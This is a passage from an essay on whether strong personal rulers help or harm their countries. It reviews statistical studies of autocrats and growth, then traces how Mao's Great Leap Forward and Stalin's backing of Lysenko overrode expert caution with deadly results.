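y = a·A + p·P + (income in each of the previous four years) + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per person. A is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and P is 1 only if the autocracy is personalist. The coefficient a gives the gap between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and p gives the further gap between personalist and institutionalised autocracies. The country effect controls for lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect controls for worldwide recessions. The model includes past income because governments often change hands during a slump, and without it a and p might partly reflect the slump rather than the change of government.

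Because the six measures of personalism agree so poorly, Blattman and colleagues ran the model with each measure, using two different lists of autocracies for one of them, for seven versions in total. The table gives each version's estimated effect on income per person in the first year after a transition, in percent. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 1 percent level.

| Measure of personalism | Compared with institutionalised autocracy | Compared with democracy |
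|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner's index, first list of autocracies | −0.99* | −0.96* |
| Gandhi and Sumner's index, second list of autocracies | −1.10* | −1.15* |
| Henisz's veto players | −0.86* | −0.90* |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's regime categories | −0.64 | −0.24 |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's eight-question index | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Polity's executive constraints | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| V-Dem's presidentialism | +0.23 | +0.03 |

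The growth penalty for personalist rule is clear in three of the seven versions, and two of those three use the same index. It does not appear with the eight-question index, but it tends to appear with the regime categories when Blattman and colleagues use other sources of income data. They therefore claim only that where autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones account for the difference. Institutionalised autocracies never differed significantly from democracies, although the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a gap of about 0.65 percent of income in either direction. The results hold when Blattman and colleagues exclude centrally planned economies, so the disasters of Chinese and Soviet planning do not explain them.

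Reading the penalty as an effect of personal rule requires an assumption that economists call sequential exogeneity. Given a country's past income, its lasting characteristics and worldwide conditions, any other shock to its income must be unrelated to its present or past type of government. This would be violated if, for example, a president saw a debt crisis coming before it reached the income figures and used the threat to take emergency powers. The model would then wrongly attribute the crash to personal rule. Blattman and colleagues warn that causal claims from this kind of evidence need caution. They also checked whether personalist governments under-report their income, which could create a false penalty, and found no consistent sign of it.

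They then tested several ways in which personal rule might slow growth. By Gandhi and Sumner's index, personalist autocracies had less private investment than institutionalised ones, though no less public investment, and they had lower productivity and more riots. By Henisz's measure, they again had lower productivity, along with fewer children in school, more child deaths, lower tax revenue and more civil war. High inflation, trade and market reform did not differ reliably by either measure.

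Most of these mechanisms concern what a ruler wants, or what investors fear he might take, and would operate even if he never made a mistake. None of the outcomes that Blattman and colleagues tested isolates errors of judgement. Lower productivity, for example, could come from bad decisions or from many other causes.

### How many autocrats are good for growth

The case for the strong leader usually rests on particular people, above all Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, so averages of this kind do not settle it. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, measured how common such leaders are, using records for 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They estimated average growth under each of 661 autocrats, compared with the average for all countries and years. By chance alone, about 2.5 percent of the autocrats should show significantly high growth and 2.5 percent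 significantly low growth. The study found significantly high growth under 3.3 percent, which is within the range of chance, and significantly low growth under 6.8 percent, which is outside that range.

Part of this imbalance may have little to do with individual leaders. Growth under the autocrats in this sample was 0.8 points a year lower on average, partly because many of them ruled countries that would have grown slowly under anyone. Suppose every autocrat had the same 0.8-point handicap and did not otherwise affect growth, and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, about what nine years of typical growth figures would give. About 6 percent of autocrats would then look significantly bad and 1 percent significantly good. A general handicap of autocracies could therefore explain the excess of bad autocrats, but the number of good ones is, if anything, higher than this handicap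 alone would produce.

Rizio and Skali's other finding is better supported. They compared growth before and after each successful autocrat took power and found no significant difference, which suggests that growth was already high when these leaders arrived. The lack of a jump is informative because they had selected these leaders for high growth, so one would expect a jump at the start of their rule even by chance. They also found that growth was lower after the bad autocrats took power, but this is weaker evidence because they had selected those leaders for low growth.

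### Why a growth record proves so little about one leader

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, asked which leaders deserve the credit or blame for growth, borrowing a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A good year may reflect a good leader, a country that usually does well, or luck. The luckier a country's results tend to be, the less credit its leader should get for any one run of them. Leaving out an adjustment for lasting differences between countries, the share of above-normal growth to credit to the leader is

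L² / (L² + N²/T)

where L is the standard deviation of leader quality, N is the standard deviation of the yearly noise in growth, and T is the leader's years in office. Easterly and Pennings estimate that in autocracies and countries in transition L is about 1.35 points and N about 5. After six years in office, the leader's share is therefore 30 percent. If growth has been 3 points above normal, the best estimate of his contribution is 0.9 points, with a margin of error of 2.2 points either way. Growth would have to run more than 7 points above normal for six years before one could be confident that he had helped at all. A leader who stays for twenty years needs only about 2.8 points. In established democracies growth is much steadier, and six years at 3 points above normal would be enough.

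Using their full method, Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish the effects of 602 of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years from zero. This is consistent with Jones and Olken, since Easterly and Pennings put the standard deviation of leader quality at 1.33 points for all countries together, close to Jones and Olken's 1.5. Leaders do affect growth, but the effect of any particular leader usually can't be distinguished from noise. In simulations where the true quality of each leader was known, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 points when every leader was assumed to be equally good.

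Only 44 leaders had significant effects on growth, 26 of them positive. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, and the 26 also included Lee Kuan Yew, Park Chung Hee of South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek, so some autocrats appear to have been good for growth. Deng Xiaoping ranked only 186th, with an effect that could be zero, partly because China's growth is so erratic and partly because it was also fast under most other Chinese leaders. Idi Amin and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire are on the negative list, but so are Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon, because the United States grew slowly under them compared with Europe during its post-war boom. Raoul Cédras, whose 1991 coup in Haiti brought on crippling foreign sanctions, ranked last. Using different income data often changes the list.

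Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to stand out. Leader quality varied somewhat more in autocracies, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the extra noise made individual autocrats harder to judge. Established democracies supplied 27 percent of the leaders but 42 percent (11 of 26) of those with a positive effect.

### Where the wider spread comes from

The economist Dani Rodrik has called autocracy a "risky gamble", and Blattman and colleagues show that growth varies much more from year to year and from country to country under both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. It is harder to say how much of this variation comes from leaders. Easterly and Pennings estimate that the variance of leader quality is about 0.7 higher in autocracies than in democracies, while the variance of the yearly noise is about 18 higher. By these estimates, leaders account for very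 little of the difference, most of which comes from things such as commodity prices, wars and weak institutions.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each leader has one constant effect for his whole time in office. Suppose a ruler governs competently for ten years, orders a ruinous invasion or currency reform in the eleventh, and then governs competently again. The model will count most of the damage as noise, even though he alone caused it. So the evidence that autocratic leaders differ only modestly in average quality shows little about how often they make sudden, serious mistakes, and top-down errors are often of this kind.

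### Decisions too rare to show up in growth

Some of these findings also apply to decisions about dangerous technologies. Even twenty years of growth figures may be too few to show whether a leader is good for the economy, so a few years of prosperity are very weak evidence that he will judge an unfamiliar technology well. This weakens the common argument that a leader should have more control because his record shows good judgement. If individual leaders do have less effect in autocracies with parties or legislatures, the same is presumably true for other kinds of decisions. However, Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions that might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping.

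The statistics are much less useful for estimating how often a single ruler will make a catastrophic choice. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil conflicts after leaders died, but they warned that such events may be too rare for a sample of 57 deaths to reveal an effect. If some disaster happens in 1 percent of country-years, there would be about three in total, on average, in the five-year periods after the 57 deaths. If the change of leader doubled the risk, the average would be about six, but at least six would occur by chance 7 percent of the time even if the risk had not changed. Decisions about whether to build a nuclear weapon or release a powerful AI model are rarer still, and the figures don't count reckless decisions that happen to end well.

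The worst outcomes may also be missing from the data. Easterly and Pennings drop every year in which a country's income per person rose or fell by more than 40 percent, because a few such observations can distort the rest and sources disagree widely about them. This removes only 0.2 percent of the sample, but the largest cases include Iraq during the Gulf War and Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring ordinary leadership, but it makes the results a poor guide to the chance of disaster.

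More basically, studies of deaths in office can detect only the effects that a successor is able to change. If a ruler made an irreversible mistake ten years before he died, it would also harm the country under the next leader. Growth would look much the same before and after his death, and researchers would wrongly conclude that he made no difference. China's income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year after his death, a contrast that is visible only because his successors were able to abandon his policies.

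## How one leader's belief became national policy in the Great Leap Forward

China's low average growth under Mao partly reflects the collapse that followed the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of 1958 to 1960 to make a peasant country an industrial power within a few years. The campaign led to the deadliest famine on record. Speeches and accounts of party meetings let historians trace almost month by month how the government came to make this mistake, which growth figures can't show. Other leaders had the formal right to stop the campaign at several points.

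### The pledge to overtake Britain

In November 1957 Mao attended a conference of communist parties in Moscow. Khrushchev had told him that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in fifteen years, and Mao replied that China might overtake Britain in the same time. According to the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech* (1957), he had asked two British communist leaders, John Gollan and Harry Pollitt, how much steel Britain could be making by then, and they said 30 million tons at most. China made 5.2 million tons that year. Mao expected it to make 10 to 12 million in five years and 40 to 45 million in fifteen, and he joked that Pollitt would be to blame if the forecast proved wrong.

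The pledge was not absurd. Reaching 40 million tons required growth of about 15 percent a year, slower than in the previous five years, and China did pass Britain in steel in 1975, three years late. Throughout the rest of the speech, Mao promoted a more dangerous idea, that determination matters more than materials. He told the delegates that Roosevelt and Churchill, with 70 million tons of steel, had needed help from Stalin, who was down to nine million. In Korea, he said, Chinese troops with a handful of guns had chased a heavily armed American army south. A leader who believes this can dismiss any engineer's report of a shortage of ore, coal or skilled workers.

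### How Mao silenced the advocates of caution

The party had already stopped one rush of this kind. In 1956, after a burst of investment had strained supplies, the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the party's leading economic official, Chen Yun, cut the plans back. They called this opposing "rash advance", and the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, supported them in an editorial that June. At a party congress in September, Zhou proposed a steel target of 10.5 to 12 million tons for 1962. Mao disliked these moves but did not prevent them, so in 1956 other leaders were able to correct economic policy.

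Mao ended the opposition to "bold advances" at a meeting in the southern city of Nanning in January 1958. In the translated *Talks At The Nanning Conference* (1958), he asked the officials to stop speaking of such opposition at all. "This is a political problem," he said, because it had discouraged 600 million people. He had marked the 1956 editorial "will not read", and asked why he should read something that attacked him. He also said that the rightists had thrown some comrades back to within 50 metres of the rightists' own position. The officials understood this as a threat, because in the campaign of 1957 the party had labelled some half a million critics as rightists, and many of them had lost their jobs or gone to labour camps.

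Mao complained that the finance and planning departments turned the Politburo into "a voting machine" by bringing it finished documents ten minutes before a meeting. This was a fair criticism, because a committee that sees no alternatives and has no time to read is a poor check on anyone. But he had responded by refusing to read the planners' reports for two years, and at Nanning he attacked their caution as well as their procedure.

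Mao's main argument made the policy almost impossible to criticize. He compared the economy to ten fingers, only one of which had a sore, but offered no evidence for the ratio. By this argument, anyone who pointed to empty warehouses or wasted money was looking at the one finger and ignoring the nine. Because Mao had fixed the proportion of success in advance, no number of reports of failure could change it.

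At a party congress in May 1958, Zhou, Chen, the economic planner Bo Yibo and the finance minister Li Xiannian all criticized themselves for their caution. Zhou asked whether he should remain premier, and the leadership kept him on. Mao kept his able advisers, unlike the dictators in Egorov and Sonin's model, who replace such advisers with mediocre ones. The advisers now used their skill to carry out plans they had opposed. In the terms of the committee model, the Politburo was as competent as before, but its members' errors became much more correlated.

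### Doubling the steel target

Bo Yibo had proposed that the government keep two sets of targets, one that it had to meet and a higher one that it hoped to meet. Mao endorsed the idea in early 1958 and extended it to the provinces. The central government's higher target became the one each province had to meet, and each province then set a still higher target of its own. Because every level of government started from the hoped-for target of the level above, a target could rise several times on the way down with no new source of ore or grain to support it.

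The plan for steel in 1958 rose as follows, from an actual output of 5.35 million tons in 1957.

| Date | Where the figure came from | Target for 1958, million tons |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National planning meeting | 6.1 |
| January 1958 | Nanning conference | 6.2 |
| March | Chengdu conference, higher plan | 7 |
| 7 June | Ministry of Metallurgical Industry | 8.2 |
| 17 June | Bo Yibo, to a Politburo meeting without Mao | 9 |
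| 18 June | Bo Yibo, after talking to Mao | 10 |
| 19 June | Mao and the metallurgy minister, Wang Heshou | 11 |
| August | Beidaihe conference | 10.7 |

The last two million tons came out of two conversations. When Mao asked Bo what industry was doing to match the farmers, Bo offered the slogan "take steel as the key link", which Mao called very correct. The next day Mao asked Wang why the country could not simply double its output. Wang indicated that it would be hard, but then said it should be all right. Either man could have refused, since Wang's ministry knew what the furnaces could produce, but Bo had criticized himself for caution a month before. Ke Qingshi, the party leader in Shanghai and an enthusiast for local steelmaking, had also just arrived in Beijing and seems to have impressed Mao.

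Officials added to Mao's optimism as well as passing it on. The ministry's report of 7 June also raised the target for 1962 to 60 million tons. Two weeks later, in the *Address by Mao Zedong to the Enlarged Meeting* (1958), Mao told the Central Military Commission that China could make 60 million tons in five years and would certainly overtake the United States in ten. Seven months earlier, in Moscow, he had expected 10 to 12 million tons in five years. His pressure had produced the new figure, which he then treated as a fact about what the country could do. Reaching it would have required growth of about 62 percent a year.

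The Politburo adopted the doubled target at an enlarged meeting in Beidaihe in the second half of August. By then two-thirds of the year had gone, and the steelworks had made only about four million tons. Mao said he feared the country would miss the target, and he spoke of the need for dictatorship and of Qin Shihuang, the first emperor. Chen Yun, who had led the opposition to rash advance, assured him that the country could meet the target. Chen worked out how and invoked party discipline to enforce it. At the end Bo brought the provincial secretaries to Mao, and they guaranteed their quotas one by one.

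Because the steelworks could not produce enough to meet Mao's target, peasants had to make up the shortfall. They built small furnaces in fields and yards all over the country, and many fed them with cooking pots and tools for lack of ore. Mao later put the number of people involved at ninety million. At the end of the year the government announced 11.08 million tons of steel, just over double the 1957 output. In 1959 it conceded that about three million tons of this had come from the primitive furnaces and was of little use to industry. The remaining eight million tons or so was about 50 percent more than in 1957, and most of the increase came from modern plants. The furnaces had added almost no usable steel, though their output had brought the announced total up to Mao's target. They had also taken people away from the autumn harvest, and part of the crop rotted in the fields.

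### Communes and the new farming methods

The communes began in the provinces. During the winter of 1957–58 some villages merged their cooperatives to build dams and canals, and Mao endorsed the mergers at the Chengdu conference in March. Pan Fusheng, the party secretary of Henan, warned that peasants would revolt if the party merged cooperatives too fast. The party removed him in May, and his successor, Wu Zhipu, combined more than 38,000 cooperatives into about 2,700, with some 4,000 households in each. Officials elsewhere could see that supporting the mergers was better for their careers than warning against them.

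On 9 August 1958 Mao told officials in Shandong that people's communes were good, and *People's Daily* made the remark a slogan. By the time the Politburo approved the communes on 29 August, its chairman had already endorsed them in public, and it could hardly have voted against them. The resolution warned against forcing peasants to join, and Mao added a passage telling local officials not to rush from collective to state ownership. Officials ignored both. By the end of the year nearly all peasants belonged to communes, which took over their land, tools and often their cooking pots, and fed them in canteens. Families who ate in the canteens and could not leave their villages had no safe way to refuse what officials demanded.

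The party also told the communes how to farm. Mao's eight-point charter for agriculture included close planting and deep ploughing. Close planting drew on the theory of Stalin's favoured agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, that plants of the same species do not compete with one another. At Beidaihe the Central Committee ordered farmers to plough a foot deep or more. In practice, crowded seedlings choked one another, and deep digging used up labour and in many places buried the fertile topsoil. Peasants knew this from experience, but they would have had to tell commune officials, who had orders to meet. Mao could correct the policy because he alone could not be accused of opposing it. In April 1959 he wrote to officials down to the level of the production team that planting could be too dense as well as too sparse, and that they should disregard unrealistic instructions from above.

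Local officials meanwhile competed to report record harvests, a practice known as "launching satellites". The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen supported this with an article suggesting that a fifteenth of a hectare could in theory yield five tons of grain or more. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tons, but the later official figure is about 200 million. Mao told officials that reporting 50 catties (25 kilograms) as 100 was a serious matter, while reporting 100 as 50 was not. But at Beidaihe he had treated agriculture's success as settled and moved on to steel, so an official who reported an ordinary harvest would have been contradicting him.

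### The Lushan conference

Mao retreated somewhat over the winter. The leadership cut the 1959 steel target in stages from 30 million tons to 13 million, and in the spring it made communes return property they had seized from villages. When the leaders met in July 1959 at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, many expected the retreat to go further. Li (1999), in *No Dissent*, recalls a cheerful mood at the start. Li Rui, then Mao's secretary and a vice minister, thought the Central Committee would amend the radical policies.

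On 14 July Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and former commander of the Chinese forces in Korea, wrote Mao a private letter, most of it mild. He praised the achievements of 1958 and described the furnaces as a costly lesson that had at least trained technicians and produced a rough geological survey of the country. But he put the losses before the gains in summing up the steel drive, and he wrote that "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" had led the party into mistakes and that some comrades thought political zeal could replace economic laws.

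Mao had Peng's letter printed and circulated among the top leaders, which turned private advice into a public challenge. Several people spoke in support of it, including Zhang Wentian, a vice foreign minister and former party leader. Mao answered them on 23 July.

In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), Mao urged everyone to listen to unpleasant words and said he had made himself do so for twenty days. He conceded that there had been shortages of vegetables, soap and hair-grips and that commune officials had extorted property from villages, but said the party had put this right in about a month. He was willing to see only a third of the canteens survive, but he dismissed a report by an Academy of Sciences team that they had no merit at all, saying it attacked one point and ignored the rest. He had used the same argument at Nanning.

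Mao then turned from the policy to its critics. He said they were not rightists but were "still thirty kilometres away from the rightists". He thought Peng had deliberately put the word "gain" second in his phrase. He said Zhou Enlai had wavered in 1956 but now stood firm, and he expected Chen Yun to do the same. He warned that if the newspapers printed nothing but bad news, the state would fall within a week and would deserve to. In that case he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants against the government, and if the army would not follow him he would raise another. With Peng, the defence minister, present, he added, "But I think the Liberation Army would follow me."

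After this nobody could side with Peng about furnaces without appearing to side with him against Mao. The Central Committee could formally overrule its chairman, but its members now believed that doing so might split the party and the army. In the same speech Mao took the main responsibility for the steel drive, which made it easier for waverers to rally to him. He also complained, fairly, that his critics had uttered "not a murmur" at Beidaihe and the two conferences after it, when the party was making the decisions, but he did not mention that he had given them reason to keep quiet at Nanning.

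The party labelled Peng and his supporters an "anti-party clique", and Li records that "no one had the courage to defend them". Lin Biao replaced Peng as defence minister, and Li lost his own post. In September Mao (1959) circulated a letter in which Peng thanked the party for criticism that had "eliminated the peril of dissension" and blamed his own "bourgeois world outlook". Peng presumably meant the first phrase as praise, but it also describes the party's loss of internal dissent.

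### The renewed Leap and the retreat

The purge spread beyond Lushan into a campaign against "right deviation," in which the party punished more than three million of its members. Officials who had scaled back the Leap that spring now had strong reason to revive it, and they reopened canteens, restarted building projects and raised the targets.

The 1959 harvest fell by about 15 percent per person, and the state collected its grain around November, three months after the Lushan plenum. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the state took a share of the harvest about 28 percent higher than in 1958, when the share was already 24 percent higher than in 1957. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The plenum was therefore the leadership's last easy chance to change course before most of the victims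 died.

According to Meng and colleagues, the government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It sent recently recruited industrial workers back to their villages and cut urban rations. It let households cook for themselves and plant small plots, and sometimes overlooked the black market in food. Even so, the 1960 harvest was worse, because people were too weak to work and had eaten the seed. In January 1961 Mao called for "investigation and study" in his *Speech At The Ninth Plenum Of The Eighth CPC Central Committee* (Mao, 1961). That year the state finally sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves that had existed throughout the worst months. China also began to import more grain than it exported.

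In January 1962 more than seven thousand officials gathered in Beijing to review what had happened. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, cited peasants in Hunan who blamed the disaster three parts on nature and seven parts on people. Mao made a brief self-criticism, accepting responsibility as chairman for the centre's mistakes. Lin Biao said that things had gone wrong because the party had not followed Mao closely enough. Liu acknowledged that many of the points in Peng's letter had been accurate, but the party did not restore Peng, on the ground that he had organised a faction. The leadership had changed the policy but upheld the punishment of the man who had asked for the change, which gave other officials reason to fear criticising policy. The Red Guards later persecuted Liu and Peng, who both died after long mistreatment, Liu in 1969 and Peng in 1974.

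### How many people died

Meng and colleagues cite three estimates, of 16.5 million deaths by Ansley Coale in 1981, 30 million by Judith Banister in 1987 and 45 million by Frank Dikötter in 2010. The estimates differ because researchers have to count excess deaths, those above the number that would have occurred without the famine:

excess deaths = (actual death rate − normal death rate) × population

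Official statistics put China's death rate at 10.8 per thousand people in 1957, 14.6 in 1959, 25.4 in 1960 and 14.2 in 1961. If the 1957 rate was normal, the excess over the last three years totals 21.8 per thousand, or about 14.5 million deaths in a population of some 665 million. Coale used similar official rates with a somewhat different baseline. Banister corrected for unregistered deaths by calculating how many people must have died for the censuses and fertility surveys to be consistent. Dikötter used local investigations in party archives, which often found far more deaths than the published statistics showed.

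Officials had reason to hide deaths, so the low estimates of the famine's death toll are probably undercounts. The archival estimates depend on a guess about how many people would have died anyway. Raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the toll by about two million over three years. Dikötter's critics argue that the rate he assumed was too low for a country as poor as China was. Estimates range from under 4 million to 55 million, but most demographic studies put the toll between the high teens and the low forties, in millions.

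### Why some places starved and others did not

Meng and colleagues found that, across 19 provinces, death rates in the famine years were higher where farmland produced more grain per person, a pattern that did not appear in other years. If the Leap had simply produced too little food, hunger would have been worst where harvests were poorest.

Meng and colleagues also found that the countryside as a whole had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people were left with an average of about 2,329 calories per person per day. The paper puts the need at 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and at 804 to stay alive. This comparison assumes that food was shared equally, which it was not. For the shortage to be general, the state would have had to take about 73 percent of the harvest, three or four times what it reported.

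Their explanation is the way the state set its grain quotas. Officials estimated how much a place would produce, subtracted what its people needed and fixed the rest as the quota. Verifying a harvest took more than a year, so they usually relied on output from two or more years earlier. Let E be the expected harvest, A the actual one and S what the villagers need. The quota is E − S, so what remains for the villagers is

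A − (E − S) = S − (E − A)

When grain quotas are based on expected harvests, the whole shortfall comes out of the villagers' food. Suppose two counties each need 100 units of grain, and one expects to grow 200 and the other 120. Their quotas are 100 and 20. If both harvests fall 15 percent short, to 170 and 102, the richer county keeps 70 units and the poorer one 82. Together they grew 272, enough to feed both counties fully and still send 72 to the cities. The richer county starves more because it lost 30 units of grain, while the poorer one lost 18.

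Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths, though they call this a rough calculation. They also estimated output from weather, soil and land area, because officials in 1959 may have falsified output figures, and found the same pattern. They then counted how many people born in each year were still alive in the 1990 census in 511 counties. The famine years again left the smallest groups of survivors where conditions for growing grain were best.

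They also tested whether the zeal of provincial leaders explains the pattern, using several measures of zeal, including the growth of steel output, the use of canteens and the scale of the 1957 purge. A province one standard deviation more productive had a death rate about 0.5 standard deviations higher during the famine. For zeal, the figure was 0.02. Zeal is harder to measure than rainfall, and the test covers at most 17 provinces, so this is weaker evidence against political causes than the difference between the two figures suggests.

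Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Central Committee took about 3 percent more excess grain than full members, because they had more to gain from promotion. They attributed 16.83 percent of the excess death rate to political rank. Readers should not rely on that figure, because the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, redid the test by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, who should otherwise be alike. The procurement gap between them was three times the average. Kung suggests that Mao promoted a few radical but low-ranked members just before the Leap to spur on the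 others. Ke Qingshi of Shanghai and Li Jingquan of Sichuan both joined the Politburo in May 1958.

Death rates differed between provinces, even under the same chairman and the same national policy. By one estimate, 18 percent of the people of Anhui died and 13 percent of those in Sichuan, while neighbouring Jiangxi lost about 1 percent. Anhui's leader, Zeng Xisheng, was an early champion of the canteens, but after the disaster he was one of the first to let households farm their own plots. Mao tolerated the experiment in 1961 and ended it in 1962, when grain was less scarce.

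### How much was Mao's doing

One could reasonably conclude that central planning caused the famine and that it would have happened under any leader. Mao did not invent the communes, the canteens or the grain quotas. Provincial leaders competed to promise more, ministries gave him impossible figures, and Liu Shaoqi and much of the leadership supported the Leap in 1958. Bad weather also reduced the harvests, although researchers disagree about how much. The rigid quota system existed before the Leap and outlasted it, and similar systems preceded the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the North Korean famine of the 1990s.

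Later events suggest that the procurement system alone did not cause the famine. Meng and colleagues note that China kept much the same system after 1961, at lower rates, and that output per person fell by 5 to 10 percent several times without another famine. The 1959 fall was larger, at 15 percent, but partly because of the Leap. The Soviet Union was still centrally planned when it had a very poor harvest in 1963, after Stalin's death, and Khrushchev bought grain abroad. Rigid quotas made a bad harvest much deadlier, but the government could still lower the quotas, open the reserves or import food once it decided to.

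Mao had heard of shortages, coercion and false reports by the time he reached Lushan, and he had already corrected some of them, so ignorance cannot be the main reason for the delay. When Peng told him more, Mao treated the information as an attack, and nobody could make him do otherwise. The percentages in the famine studies do not measure the effect of this reaction, because they explain why deaths differed between places, and a decision that affected every province at once does not show up in a comparison between them. If the leadership had cut procurement in the autumn of 1959, far fewer people might have died in every province while the differences between provinces stayed the same.

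Responsibility is probably most fairly divided by stage. Many people share the blame for the folly of 1958, to which Mao contributed by punishing caution beforehand. He bears much more of the blame for the Leap's continuation after July 1959, because a majority at Lushan might have preferred a quiet retreat and only he could turn the meeting around.

### Overrating a new technology

In *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons*, the economist Xu Chenggang (2018) argues that the harm from industrial revolutions comes from people who overestimate and abuse the power of new technologies. Convinced that the latest breakthroughs surpass all earlier knowledge, they rush to replace social systems that took centuries to develop. His chief example is central planning, which governed a third of the world's population at its height. Some intellectuals adopted it because they believed humans could now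 understand and control a whole society. Xu was responding to prominent figures who claimed that big data and AI could finally make a planned economy work.

Xu does not discuss the Great Leap, but much of it fits his account. Mao took the success of Soviet industry, and a theory of how crops grow, as reasons to reorganise the lives of more than 500 million peasants within months. In other ways it fits badly. The backyard furnace was an old and poor technology, and Mao's mistake was to overrate how far mass enthusiasm could make up for that. Xu also blames the hubris of intellectuals, but the planners and engineers of 1958 mostly urged caution until Mao stopped them.

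Xu also goes too far in claiming that every revolutionary innovation has come from markets and private initiative, and that planners can only follow. The Soviet state launched the first satellite six weeks before Mao's speech in Moscow, where Mao cited it as proof that the West had fallen behind for good. The satellite was a real breakthrough by a state programme, but it did not support the conclusion Mao drew from it about steel, farming and willpower. Success in one field can mislead a leader about others, even if no one overrated the original technology.

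Xu's warning about AI is that governments and large monopolies may use their command of data to control society and replace the market. The version on his business school's website also lists curtailing free speech among the dangers, but the version that the Chinese news outlet Caixin published, *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI*, does not include those words.

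## How a leader's favoured theory displaces expert judgement

The close planting that damaged China's harvests in 1958 came from Trofim Lysenko, who by then had dominated Soviet agricultural science for twenty years. But Mao's own beliefs did most of the harm in the Great Leap. Stalin, and later Khrushchev, gave Lysenko's theory state backing against the advice of most experts.

### A quick cure for Soviet farming

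Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. Its best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about fifty countries and organised a national network of breeding stations. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, overtook him. Lysenko promoted vernalization, which means chilling winter wheat seeds so that farmers can sow them in spring and avoid the frosts that kill autumn seedlings. The effect is real, but researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it without seeing any rise in yields. Lysenko claimed that it would raise yields greatly. He also claimed that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists knew to be false.

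In November 1929 four leading specialists called the technique promising and advised thorough trials before farms adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered farms to use it anyway. Geneticists were offering new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko said he needed two or three. Forced collectivisation had caused a crisis in farming, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, so officials had strong reasons to prefer the shorter timeline.

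Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, writes that improved varieties were of little use unless someone delivered new seed to the collective farms every year, through a countryside in chaos. Farms could apply Lysenko's simpler methods without such deliveries, and his methods did not imply that anything was wrong with collectivisation.

By 1935 vernalization clearly took far too much labour and could make seeds less likely to sprout. The journalist Boris Burda reports in *Revelations in Science* that the breeder Petr Konstantinov analysed the results that year and put the gain at about 4 kilograms per hectare, a twentieth of what Lysenko claimed. Soviet wheat fields typically yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare even in the 1940s, so the true gain was about half of one percent. Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

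Russia had seen bad ideas about wheat before Lysenko's. *Lysenkoism as a Global Phenomenon* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov) notes that the Demchinskiis had promoted a similar cure-all for cereals, which was rejected. Scientists could still reject a theory that had no powerful patron.

### Stalin's ruling of 1948

Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935, and Lysenko took it in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 members, including the two presidents who served between Vavilov and Lysenko, Aleksandr Muralov and Georgy Meister. In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

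Even so, universities went on teaching genetics for another decade, and biologists went on criticising Lysenko. In December 1945 the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, opposed his election to its Presidium. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the party's science section, attacked him before party officials. Lysenko appealed to Stalin and, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, offered to resign. Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

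Historians disagree about how close Lysenko came to losing. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks Lysenko had almost lost the first round when he turned to Stalin. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was bound to win, because Stalin had written to him privately in October 1947, promising the party's support. In the letter, Stalin called the ideas of the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his theory, the only scientific ones in biology. If Borinskaya and colleagues are right, the party's head of science did not know that Stalin had already decided the question.

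Stalin had several reasons for backing Lysenko. Like Lysenko, he believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life. The Cold War made him suspicious of scientists with Western ties, and a famine after the war had killed about two million people. Late in 1946, Stalin had given Lysenko 200 grams of branching wheat, a type with several heads on one stalk. Lysenko promised it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual figure, although he knew that earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed.

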